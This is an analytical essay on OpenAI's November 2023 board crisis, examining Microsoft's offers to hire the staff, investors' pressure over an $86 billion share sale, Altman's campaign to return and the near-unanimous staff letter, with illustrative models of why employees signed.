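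Spread over about 770 employees, $25 billion comes to roughly $32 million each. A Bloomberg headline from that week, in a collection of articles reposted by plawiuk (2023), put OpenAI engineers' earnings at $800,000 a year. Even if everyone at OpenAI had earned that much, a year's pay for the whole company would have been about $616 million, so most of the $25 billion must have been for equity. This was an odd thing for Microsoft to consider buying, because the employees' stakes would have lost most of their value if they left OpenAI, and Microsoft's hiring would have helped to cause that loss.

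The offers became broader over four days, but none of them looks like a contract.

| Date | What Microsoft offered | How it made the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 18 November | A subsidiary to support Altman | Private text message, with papers not yet filed |
| Sunday 19 November | Jobs for Altman, Brockman and "colleagues" | Public statement without terms |
| By Monday 20 November | Positions for all OpenAI employees | Assurances that the staff letter cited |
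| Tuesday 21 November | A role with matching compensation for any employee who needed one | Post on X by Scott |

Sources told Business Insider that the assurances behind the staff letter were only verbal and not final. The $25 billion was an internal estimate that became public only through the lawsuit, so employees could not have relied on it. Scott promised in his post to match their "compensation" but did not specify whether that included equity, which for many of them was worth far more than their salaries. Microsoft never had to decide whether to match the equity, because Altman returned to OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the plan.

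Someone who resigned on Monday would have been relying on Microsoft's reputation and its need for their skills. A senior researcher could be fairly confident of both, but an employee in finance or recruitment had less reason to be, since Microsoft already had many people doing those jobs.

Keeping the promise would also have caused Microsoft some trouble. Its staff were already complaining about "different classes of employees", according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff*. Microsoft would have had to pay for a new laboratory while perhaps still owing OpenAI billions under existing contracts.

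### Did Microsoft want the staff or Altman's return?

Nadella has given much the same account of the removal since the week it happened. On Monday 20 November, he said the board had mentioned only "some breakdown in communications" and added, "I've not been told about anything" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). At the trial, he said Microsoft's first concern had been whether there was a serious problem, such as fraud or a security risk, and that he never got a clear answer. He told the jury, "It's sort of 'amateur city' as far as I'm concerned," and guessed that "jealousies" or poor communication had played a part (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

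Molo, Musk's lawyer, argued that Nadella did know the reason, because the board had announced that Altman was not consistently candid, which Molo called a "pretty definitive statement". Lopatto, who was covering the trial, was not persuaded and recalled how much people had speculated about what the phrase meant. Nadella's complaint seems fair, because a company selling OpenAI's models to its own customers needed to know whether Altman had been less than candid about those models. His theory about jealousy is much weaker, because he has described no evidence for it and the directors had evidence against Altman that they had not shown Nadella.

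He said that people had begun by leaving and were now talking about "creating a new company", and that he worried Altman and Brockman would go to Google or to xAI, Musk's AI company. He also worried that recruiters would hire away the employees one by one, and testified that "we wanted to hang on to the band."

It is less clear how hard Nadella pushed for Altman's return. Fortune (2026) writes that he worked with Altman to pressure the board to reverse its decision, but Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He had good reason to deny it, since Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping to engineer a "coup" against the nonprofit's directors. Both accounts could be accurate, because Nadella could have helped Altman negotiate, turned down a compromise and prepared jobs for the staff without telling the directors that they had to take Altman back. In his testimony,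 he came close to admitting that he wanted Altman reinstated. The American Bazaar reports him saying that he needed to be the adult in the room and get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return to leadership.

Nadella probably most wanted OpenAI to stay intact under Altman. In his deposition he said that hiring the staff "was definitely not my preferred thing" in "a world of bad choices", and that the worst outcome was for everyone to leave for Microsoft's competition. He might also have accepted an intact OpenAI under Murati or Shear, because Microsoft's contracts were with the company, not Altman. At the trial he said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". By the weekend he had reason to doubt that it could. Scott's email described a "whole horde" of employees who had contacted Altman and Brockman and said they would resign.

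On this reading, the job offer meant that Nadella would get the OpenAI he wanted if the directors gave in, or Altman and the staff if they didn't. He did not need to choose between these outcomes on Sunday night, which may be why he kept saying on Monday that he was open to both.

### How the offer changed the employees' threat

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave en masse and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

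A threat to resign only works if the other side believes the employee would really leave. Most people who dislike a decision at work do not resign over it, because they need the income and would have to start again among strangers. Microsoft's offer largely removed these reasons to stay, since employees could leave OpenAI and keep their pay, their colleagues and their boss.

Microsoft's offer also made staying at OpenAI less attractive. Suppose an employee rates working at OpenAI without Altman at 100 and quitting with no job lined up at 60, so a threat to quit isn't credible. Microsoft's offer might raise the value of leaving to 90, which is still not enough. But if half the research staff take the offer, staying may be worth only 70 to that employee, and leaving becomes the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an offer to everyone can persuade an employee to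 leave when the same offer to that employee alone would not.

Toner has a reason to stress Microsoft's role, because it is more flattering to attribute the board's defeat to a trillion-dollar company's intervention than to the board's own lack of preparation. The order of events supports only part of her account. Brockman and three researchers resigned on Friday, when Microsoft was publicly supporting Murati. Scott was writing about mass resignations on Sunday morning, and Altman and Murati were discussing an employees' letter that night, before the board had announced Shear. The revolt would have happened without Microsoft's offer, although the offer could make it more dangerous.

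Executives at Salesforce and Nvidia had also tried to recruit OpenAI's researchers before Scott's post, according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*. Microsoft's offer still made even the best researchers' threats to leave more believable, because only Microsoft could offer the staff something close to the jobs they already had. It had a licence to OpenAI's technology, supplied its computers, and was offering to take everyone, including people whom nobody else was trying to hire. Salesforce and Nvidia could not easily have reproduced OpenAI, and a start-up founded by Altman would have had the people but would have needed months to get the computing power.

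The employees still might not have carried out their threat. They stood to lose a planned sale of their stakes at a company valuation of $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) noted that moving to Microsoft would also cost them a lot. Many might have hesitated to sign a Microsoft contract. But the directors could only find out by refusing, and if the employees did leave, there would be almost no company left to govern.

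The offer also changed what the directors could hope to achieve by refusing. Toner had told managers that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That argument has some force if destroying the company would stop or slow work that the directors thought unsafe. But after Sunday night, Altman and most of the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, a for-profit company answerable to its shareholders, where OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no say. Altman's return under a new nonprofit board was arguably better for the mission, even by the standards of people who did not trust him. This is probably what Toner meant by a change in the "calculus", and it explains the board's retreat better than fear of losing the staff does.

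### What earlier notice could have achieved

The directors never asked Microsoft to join their coalition and seem to have assumed that it would stay neutral. Its contracts would continue whoever ran OpenAI, it had no vote, and Nadella's statement on Friday appeared to confirm that it would carry on as before. But Microsoft had made them no promise about what it would do if the staff started to leave.

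Telling Nadella weeks before the vote would have been reckless. He and Altman spoke directly and often, and Altman had been a very accommodating partner. During negotiations in 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he preferred "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Nadella was unlikely to help dismiss him for being less than candid with a nonprofit's directors. Word could also have reached Altman before the vote through Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board.

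The directors' case would also have been awkward to present, because one of their complaints reportedly concerned Microsoft's own test in India, which Altman had not told them about. Microsoft could have confirmed what happened, but it might have wanted to defend its role.

Telling Nadella on Thursday night or Friday morning would have been much safer. All four directors had signed by then, so a leak could have changed the result only if one of them switched sides overnight, and they had already taken that risk by telling Murati. A leak might have given Altman a few more hours to rally his supporters, but he rallied them quickly anyway after Friday's announcement.

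With those hours, a director could have told Nadella the first thing he wanted to know, that there was no fraud or security breach, and described one or two of the incidents the directors had witnessed. The directors could have promised that Microsoft would keep its access to the models and, in return, asked Nadella not to recruit OpenAI's staff for a month while outside lawyers investigated. Lawyers would have needed to check the recruiting pause against competition law, and Nadella would surely have wanted an exception for anyone about to join Google.

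Nadella might well have refused. He said at the trial that he "didn’t think the challenge was safety", and once people began resigning he had strong reasons to make an offer, whatever he had said on Friday morning. But if he had refused, the directors would have known that Microsoft was prepared to hire the people they were counting on, and they could have used the weekend to give those people a reason to stay, before Altman had a subsidiary to go to.

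## Investors, the pending share sale and Altman's campaign to return

Microsoft could accept either outcome, since Altman and the researchers would work for it or for its partner, OpenAI, but OpenAI's venture capital investors needed Altman back at OpenAI. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that the investors' stakes might become worthless if he stayed at Microsoft.

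The investors began trying to remove the four directors almost immediately, but they had no vote and a weak legal case. Most employees also had a financial stake in OpenAI, and many were about to sell part of it, so Altman's removal threatened their savings as well as their jobs.

### What the investors could do to the directors

The venture firms included Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global, Khosla Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. Most had bought in through a $300 million purchase of existing stakes in April 2023, which valued OpenAI at $29 billion. In return they got a place in a "waterfall", an arrangement that pays out profits to different groups of holders in a fixed order. Fortune (2023) pointed out that week that they got no board seats or control.

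Thrive and Sequoia were in touch with both Microsoft and Altman over the weekend, according to the Financial Times. One person involved told the paper that the effort to reverse the decision had been under way "since the minute" the board dismissed him. Fortune relayed a report that Tiger Global and Sequoia were negotiating privately. One leading investor was confident that the board would be gone by the end of the weekend, but it was not.

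Investors could also refuse to put in more money. That might have hurt OpenAI eventually, but not within five days, and Microsoft was by far the largest backer anyway.

The investors knew little about why the directors had acted. Investors and managers privately pressed the board for details and got none, according to a Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets. One investor told the Financial Times that the two sides had argued about moving too fast and "that's it", although Lightcap's memo that Saturday ruled out safety practices as the reason. Robison reported that Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement for doing as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about advanced AI.

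It is less clear whether anyone threatened to sue. According to another Fortune article (2023), Forbes reported on Saturday a plan for investors to team up with Microsoft, threaten lawsuits and withhold computing. Only Microsoft could have withheld the computing, and it spent that evening preparing a subsidiary for Altman instead. By Monday the plan sounded more tentative. Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023) reported that some investors were studying their options with legal advisers, but that it was unclear whether they would sue. Mathews's sources described legal action as one option among several, and she could not establish what the investors would allege.

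A lawsuit by the investors would have been hard to win, because they had signed agreements putting OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns. They could have argued that the directors' carelessness had damaged OpenAI's mission as well as their returns. But a state attorney general normally enforces the duties of a charity's directors, and a court might have refused to let investors sue to enforce them.

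An employee at one venture firm nonetheless told the Financial Times that "the threat of the lawsuit was taken seriously" and helped get people to negotiate. This person had an interest in believing that the investors mattered. The directors had also been discussing Altman's return since Saturday, before Reuters published anything about lawyers. Several people with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times, in the same article, that the staff revolt was the main reason the board gave way.

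Investors certainly considered suing. Telling reporters about it also threatened the directors, who presumably saw the coverage, but none of these reports names an investor who made the threat to a director in person.

The clearest legal pressure on a director came from the OpenAI lawyer who warned the directors about their duties. According to Toner, the lawyer told her that she would breach those duties unless she resigned immediately. Investors worried about their money may have prompted the warning, but there is no direct evidence of this. Toner gave her account within weeks, so it is fairly good evidence that the conversation took place. She refused to resign and stayed on the board until the settlement, so her account is poor evidence that such pressure worked.

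### The $86 billion share sale

OpenAI's employees held profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. These units are claims on the company's future profits. Employees could not sell them on a stock exchange, so someone with units worth millions on paper might have had little cash until OpenAI arranged a sale.

OpenAI let employees sell their shares through tender offers, in which investors offer to buy stakes at a set price and each holder decides whether to sell. In the autumn of 2023 Thrive was leading one. Clark first reported a valuation of at least $80 billion in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*. The figure later settled at $86 billion, almost three times the April valuation. According to HRKatha, a human resources news site, OpenAI would issue no new equity. All the money would therefore go to the sellers.

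The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion and perhaps more, according to The Information. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million of this. At a valuation of $86 billion, $1 billion would buy about 1.2 percent of the company, but if its roughly 770 employees had sold equal amounts and nobody else had sold, each would have received about $1.3 million. Their stakes varied widely. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, estimated that key employees' units were going to be worth more than $10 million each.

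When the directors removed Altman, the sale was in its final stages and could have closed as early as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. By Saturday night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. On Monday, after the board appointed Shear, Mathews reported that the deal would probably fail without Altman. Within a day of his return, it was back on track at the same $86 billion valuation. OpenAI then gave employees an extra month to decide, until 5 January 2024. That February, Trusted Insight reposted a report on the deal letting employees sell at that valuation.

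The sale's prospects rose and fell with Altman's for five days. Any employee following the news could see this, whatever Thrive told them.

Beltran (2023), in *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital*, writes that Thrive had invested nearly $130 million at the $29 billion valuation, a stake that would be worth roughly $385 million on paper at $86 billion. Because Thrive hadn't yet completed the new share purchase, it might also have been able to pull out or ask for a lower price.

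Fortune reported that Lightcap phoned Kushner, Thrive's founder, within an hour of learning about the removal. Lightcap expected him to be panicked, but by Lightcap's account Kushner didn't ask about the investment. He asked how Lightcap and the company were and what he could do to help. The two spoke around the clock for the next five days.

Lightcap told this flattering story for a magazine profile of Kushner, whose firm was buying units from Lightcap's colleagues. But even if Kushner was as kind as Lightcap says, the calls connected the main buyer to Lightcap, who, with fellow managers Murati and Jason Kwon, led the staff's effort to bring Altman back. Kushner could have influenced the staff through Lightcap without speaking to a director or making a threat.

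### What the removal did to an employee's wealth

Suppose an employee holds units worth $2 million if OpenAI survives and nothing if it doesn't. With Altman in charge, the employee thinks the company has a 90 percent chance of surviving, so the units have an expected value of $1.8 million. After his removal, the employee lowers that chance to 40 percent, and the expected value falls to $0.8 million. In this invented example, the removal lowers the expected value of the employee's units by $1 million over a weekend, even though their job and salary haven't changed.

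A new employer that matched the full $2 million would remove the financial risk of leaving. Microsoft's public promise was vaguer, so the employee might see only a 70 percent chance of receiving the full amount.

| Situation | Chance of getting the $2 million | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns to OpenAI | 90% | $1.8 million |
| Employee stays at OpenAI without Altman | 40% | $0.8 million |
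| Employee leaves for a certain match | 100% | $2.0 million |
| Employee leaves for a probable match | 70% | $1.4 million |

An employee who cared only about money and had some doubts about Microsoft would prefer Altman's return to leaving, and leaving to staying without him. This employee would have good reason to threaten to quit unless Altman came back, because the threat might restore the $1.8 million, and if the directors refused, leaving would still be better than staying.

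The example leaves out that people could quit OpenAI and still have units to sell, as the three former employees who planned to sell did. Someone who quit alone might have lost only the units they hadn't yet earned. But if hundreds quit together, everyone's OpenAI units would lose most of their value, including those of people who had left years before. An offer to match equity was most valuable in that case, and Microsoft's estimate of about $25 billion for taking on the staff allowed for it.

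There is strong evidence that employees had a great deal of money at stake and that Altman's removal endangered it. It is harder to establish how far the money drove their behaviour. A former employee who signed the staff letter later recalled many conversations, on Slack and in person, about how the crisis would affect the share sale, and said that people had millions of dollars at stake. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in 2025 that nothing supported the idea that staff had acted only for money.

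Both explanations could be right, since people can worry about their savings and also about their colleagues and their work. A purely financial explanation doesn't fit Brockman and the three researchers who resigned on Friday, because they left before the sale had closed and before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and their departure made the sale less likely. Former employees are also easier to believe on this than OpenAI's lawyers, who were defending its restructuring plan, though one person's memory can't establish what hundreds of people were thinking.

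The directors could have reduced this pressure by waiting until the sale closed. An employee in the example who had sold $500,000 worth of units would have kept that money, and the removal would have cut the average value of their holdings by $750,000 instead of $1 million. But waiting at least another month would have given Altman more time to find out about the plan. Investors would also have paid up to $1 billion at a price the directors knew their plan might lower, which could have given those investors much stronger grounds to sue than they had for the lawsuit they were considering.

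The board would have been safer addressing the share sale on Friday, the day it removed Altman. The directors could have told employees that OpenAI still supported the sale and would extend the deadline, as it later did, and asked Thrive whether it would keep to its price. Even if Thrive had said no, employees would have heard that the board had thought about their money, which might have given the board a few more days.

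### Altman's campaign from home

Altman's first idea was to start another AI company. The New York Times reported that by Saturday he and Brockman were pitching one to investors. Two investors told the Financial Times that their funds would support him whether he started a company or returned to OpenAI.

Altman's friends Brian Chesky, the chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, and Ron Conway, a well-connected venture investor, helped to change his mind. Chesky told him he should "fight back at least a little more", according to Rogelberg (2025), *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*.

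Chesky had been involved from the start. Minutes after the board's announcement, Altman texted him "So brutal", and they spoke on a video call with Brockman. According to NDTV, Chesky asked why the board had done it, and Altman said some directors might have had complaints. Once Chesky understood that it wasn't a criminal matter, he phoned Nadella. The directors never clearly told Nadella whether it was criminal, so Chesky, a friend of Altman's, may have been the first person to reassure him.

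Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Altman ran the campaign from his house in San Francisco. He brought in Chesky, former employees, lawyers and Chris Lehane, a communications consultant. Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman insisted several times that every director who had supported his removal must resign.

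The most serious claim is that Altman told Murati privately that his team was doing "opposition research", meaning a search for damaging information, on her and the others responsible for removing him. Altman later said he did not remember saying this, which is not a denial. If he did say it, he was threatening the interim chief executive, who had good reason to fear that he would learn what she had given Sutskever. Such a threat could help explain why she wouldn't tell her team about her part in the case against him, but it probably doesn't explain why she worked for his return. She gave other reasons for that, and her messages to Microsoft show her pursuing it with some energy.

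The rest of the campaign was ordinary public relations, and the directors had almost no answer to it. One person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that Altman's "superpower is getting people onside". Another, who had worked with two of the directors, thought the board had probably underestimated his "PR campaign" and faced legal limits on what it could say. On Saturday night most of OpenAI's employees, including Murati, publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, in what Patel and Nishball called "the night of a hundred hearts".

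Chesky was also a friend of Emmett Shear, the board's last appointee, and helped arrange conversations between Shear, Altman and the company. He later told CNBC that Shear's appointment was the hardest moment of the five days, because the board had led Altman to believe he was coming back. Altman's texts to Murati that Sunday night also show his surprise.

Altman thinks the campaign was decisive. In a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that he was "reasonably confident" OpenAI would have fallen apart without Chesky and Conway. He said they had worked around the clock and stopped him from making several mistakes. He was thanking friends and may have overstated their role. In the same post he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", which is milder than the "incredible betrayal" he described to the jury the following year.

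By Tuesday OpenAI's senior managers had joined Altman at his home and were updating the staff from there, although Shear was still chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *The Coups and Concessions That Brought Altman Back to OpenAI* (2023) reported that Murati posted a message to the whole company on Slack, "Still working on it…", with a picture of herself and other executives.

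## The staff letter

Nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed a letter threatening to leave by the time managers were updating employees from Altman's house. People close to the talks told the Financial Times that the staff revolt was the main reason the board gave way, so it matters how many signatories meant what they signed. Some have since said they felt pressure to sign, and others have said they never wanted to work at Microsoft.

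### From the first resignations to Sunday night

The directors expected Brockman to stay as president after they took away his board seat, but he quit the same day. By his own account, summarised in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, he hung up the call and told his wife, "We have to leave." He emailed staff that he was resigning "based on today's news", according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. On X he wrote that he was "super proud" of what they had built since starting in his apartment eight years earlier (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*).

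Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor resigned after him that day. Pachocki was OpenAI's director of research, and Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis describe Pachocki and Sidor as key leaders on GPT-4 and its planned successor. All four men resigned before they had offers from Microsoft, which gave their colleagues good evidence that at least some people would really leave.

Brockman remembers employees "just streaming out of the office". He says they cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and packed into backyards around the Bay Area to give speeches about what to do next. He was describing support for himself and may have exaggerated the mood, but hundreds of people could contradict him if the gatherings hadn't happened. According to the notes for the podcast episode *Greg Brockman*, people close to Altman were at his house on Saturday morning, designing a backup company called "Phoenix".

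That night most employees declared their support for Altman and Brockman by posting hearts on social media, which carried little risk and committed them to nothing. After the board appointed Shear on Sunday, dozens of employees reportedly announced that they were resigning, and dozens posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Some stayed up all night arguing about what to do. By Monday morning many had already taken Altman's side in public, so signing a letter was a smaller step than it would have been on Friday.

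Employees had some version of the letter by Sunday night, because Altman asked Murati then whether it was time to send it. They must have finished it later, since the final text mentions the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023) time-stamps its report of Nadella's announcement at 12:17 on Monday morning and its report of the letter at 6:49. The organisers therefore had about six and a half hours to finish the wording and start collecting names.

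Business Insider reported that a group of longtime employees with the most influence and the most money at stake drafted the letter. Murati, the chief technology officer, signed first, so a junior employee who opened the document would have seen her name at the top and perhaps their own manager's not far below.

### The charges and the demands

Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* printed the letter in full. The signatories told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and accused them of:

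- jeopardising the company's work and mission by the way they removed Altman and Brockman
- never providing written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests for specific facts
- negotiating in bad faith with the senior managers
- replacing Murati within two days, against the company's interests
- telling managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission"

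The complaint about evidence holds only for written evidence, since Murati, at least, had heard the directors' reasons. The directors also had written evidence, the Sutskever memo, but employees had not seen it. The charge of bad faith probably refers to the directors' search for a new chief executive, which they had continued while discussing Altman's return.

Employees treated Toner's remark about the company's destruction as clearly damning, although they had all signed agreements putting the charter ahead of financial returns. Few probably expected a director to take that priority so literally, especially with the share sale about to close.

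In the letter, the employees neither denied that Altman had misled the board nor praised him. Someone who thought he was a poor manager, or even a dishonest one, could sign it without contradiction. Murati, who had complained about him for more than a year, signed it.

The signatories wanted every current director to resign. They also wanted the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Hurd was a former director, and Taylor was a technology executive with close ties to Altman, according to Wired. Only directors could elect directors, so the four had to choose their successors before they left. If they had resigned without doing so, as many employees probably wished, nobody would have had the power to reinstate Altman.

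The threat is oddly worded. The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, which left each person free to stay. They said Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone. They then wrote, "We will take this step imminently", unless the board met their demands. This suggested that they had all decided to go, though they gave no deadline.

### How many people signed

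Monday's reports gave different signature counts depending on when they were written. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500, and the journalist Kara Swisher posted a figure of 505. Silicon Republic found 599 names on the published copy but reported that about 700 people had signed by press time. The Decoder (2023) relayed running totals from two employees, Lilian Weng and Will Depue. The highest figure that day appeared in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times.

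| Time on Monday 20 November (Pacific) | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early reports | Nearly 500, then 505 | Neowin; Swisher, quoted by Engadget |
| Not given | 599 on the published copy | Silicon Republic |
| Not given | About 650 | Weng, quoted by The Decoder |
| Not given | About 700 | Silicon Republic |
| Not given | 730 | Depue, quoted by The Decoder |
| 2:10 p.m. | 738 | Wired |
| End of the day | 747 | The Irish Times |

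The reported figures differ mostly because people kept signing. Some later reports give lower numbers, but only as minimums. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported "more than 700" an hour and a half after Wired reported 738, and *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (Good Morning America, 2023) reported "at least 725" on Tuesday. The usual final figure is 745. Some accounts say more than 750, which would take only a few more signatures than the Financial Times counted.

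The staff size is also approximate. Swisher compared her 505 signatures with a staff of 700, while nearly everyone else used 770, which may include the people who had just resigned. With 770 employees, 738 signatures is 96 percent and 750 is 97 percent, which leaves about 20 to 32 people who did not sign. The Associated Press, in a story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it had obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI. A few false names would not change the result.

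The speed of signing is more informative than the final total. About two-thirds of the staff had signed by the time of the early news reports, so anyone who signed later could read that most of their colleagues already had. By early afternoon 738 had signed, and the rest of the day added only nine.

### Why people signed

Some employees were plainly loyal to Altman. Four had resigned without waiting for a letter, and hundreds more had backed him publicly when the directors still seemed likely to win. Altman had said in an interview earlier that year that he still approved every hire, so most of the staff owed him their jobs in some sense. But one employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars and equity were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

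Employees had a lot of money at stake. Sohail reports in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* that base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth about $2 million over four years. That is about $800,000 a year, more than 60 percent of it in equity. The pending share sale was also at risk. The letter doesn't mention equity, but this is weak evidence against the financial explanation, because employees asking for Altman's return were unlikely to say they wanted to sell their units.

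Other employees feared for the company itself. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote on X that unless Altman and Brockman came back, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". The danger was real, though Brown had an interest in making the threat sound serious. On Monday OpenAI customers who wanted an alternative were contacting the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection posted that the events were "so sad" and invited OpenAI's people to "come run with us".

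Employees' fear for the company is hard to separate from fear for their savings, because the same event threatened both. A researcher who wanted to finish the next model and a colleague who wanted to buy a house both had reason to sign the letter.

Wired reported that many employees were also frustrated at how little the board had told them about the firing. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" wrote that the episode had shown him "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions", which he contrasted with the benevolence of Microsoft. Reason (2023) quotes the post with approval. He was objecting to the nonprofit's control of the company, not just to the four directors.

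Not everyone who declined to sign supported the four directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and one of the few known non-signers, thought the board should resign but objected to details of the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises Aschenbrenner's objection as that the employees did not ask for the new board to be independent. They did ask for two "independent" directors, but Taylor was one of their suggestions, so Aschenbrenner may have doubted that the directors would be independent of Altman.

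Aschenbrenner also said there was pressure to sign, and some of the employees who spoke to Business Insider felt it too. His later treatment suggests why. OpenAI fired him in 2024, officially for leaking. He says that in interviews before the firing, the company asked about his team's "loyalty to the company" and his actions during the board crisis. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he denies leaking. He says the company told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a security memo he had shared with the board. His refusal to sign may have made managers suspicious of him, but he does not say he was fired for it.

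Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that if people who didn't sign were frozen out afterwards, many others probably signed to protect themselves, and the 95 percent figure "becomes meaningless". That conclusion is too strong. It depends on non-signers having been frozen out, and he describes one case in detail. It was also unclear on Monday morning who would win. An employee who wanted only to be safe had to weigh Altman's resentment if he returned against the board's if he didn't, and the first few hundred signatories were openly insulting the people who legally controlled their employer. Self-protection better explains the signatures added later, when nearly everyone had signed and a missing name would stand out.

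There is some evidence that employees remained nervous about disagreeing in public. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published a letter asking for the right to warn about risks. The four current OpenAI employees who signed it all did so anonymously. That letter was about a different subject, and criticising an employer under one's own name is risky anywhere, but the anonymous signatures make the reports of pressure more believable.

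Most employees who signed probably did so because they were angry at the board and feared that the company would collapse. Both feelings were widespread and appear in what employees wrote at the time, and neither required anyone to admire Altman. They also gave the signers no particular reason to stay united afterwards. Two days after Altman's return, Fortune (2023) warned that some of OpenAI's best people might still leave, as the Amodeis had done. Six months later, in a week when old divisions over safety had reopened, Goldman (2024) looked back on the November staff as "a model of unity" in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*.

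### How the signatures could have spread

People often decide whether to join a protest by looking at how many others have joined. Sociologists describe this with a threshold, here the share of colleagues who must have signed before a given employee will. An employee with a threshold of zero will sign even if no one else has, while one with a threshold of 75 percent will wait until three-quarters of the company has signed.

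Suppose OpenAI's 770 employees fell into five groups. All the numbers are invented:

- 100 people sign at once.
- 250 sign when 10 percent of the staff (77 people) have signed.
- 250 sign at 40 percent (308 people).
- 145 sign at 75 percent (578 people).
- 25 never sign.

The first 100 signatures are enough to bring in the second group, and each group then brings in the next.

| Signatures so far | Share of the staff | What happens next |
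|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | The 250 people who needed 10% sign |
| 350 | 45% | The 250 people who needed 40% sign |
| 600 | 78% | The 145 people who needed 75% sign |
| 745 | 97% | Nobody else signs |

Now suppose the second group is slightly more cautious and signs only after 20 percent of the staff, or 154 people, have signed. The first 100 sign, but the second group is still waiting for 54 more, so the letter stops at 100. It gets 645 fewer signatures because a third of the staff became slightly more cautious, though nobody's opinion of Altman or the board has changed. Even a threshold of 13 percent would have stopped the letter, because 13 percent of 770 is just over 100.

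The letter could also have stalled later. If the thresholds were unchanged but 30 people in the second group never signed, the count would go from 100 to 320 to 570 and stop there, eight short of the 578 that the last group needs. The final total would be 175 signatures lower because of those 30 refusals.

A small change in how safe it feels to sign can therefore decide whether a letter has 100 names or 745. Signing felt safer at OpenAI that night because Microsoft had offered jobs, Murati's name was at the top of the letter, and everyone had seen from Saturday's hearts how many of their colleagues supported Altman. The directors could do little to counter this. They could have promised that nobody would suffer for refusing to sign, but if Altman came back, he would decide whether to keep that promise.

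The example can't show that the signatures at OpenAI spread in this way. The total would be the same if 745 people had wanted Altman back and cared nothing for what their colleagues did. The rising count on Monday doesn't distinguish the two cases, because sincere supporters also wake up at different times, and Brockman says that so many people tried to sign that they temporarily crashed Google Docs. Distinguishing them would require either the results of a secret ballot or a record of the order in which people signed and what each of them could see at the time.

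A person's threshold is how many others they want to see act before they do. A high threshold isn't evidence of insincerity, because people wait for others for honest reasons as well as cowardly ones. A junior engineer on a work visa, for example, might have wanted Altman back more than anyone and still not dared to be among the first hundred to sign.

### Whether employees would have left

Employees could sign the letter in a minute without yet giving up their jobs. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees in December 2023, and one called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". According to Sohail's summary, a current employee said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the big technology companies. Another former employee said that people at OpenAI "look down on what they consider legacy companies".

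Employees also had practical doubts about Microsoft's verbal promise to match their pay. One thought the company was unlikely to make up for their lost equity. If it had matched only salary, someone on the typical package of $800,000 a year would have kept $300,000. Microsoft had also laid off more than 10,000 people earlier in 2023, which probably made the promise less reassuring.

Leaving might have cost employees even more than they realised. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, found that he would lose the equity he had already earned unless he signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the share sales that were their only way to turn units into cash. If the same terms applied in November 2023, the first people to resign would have discovered them, and their colleagues would soon have heard.

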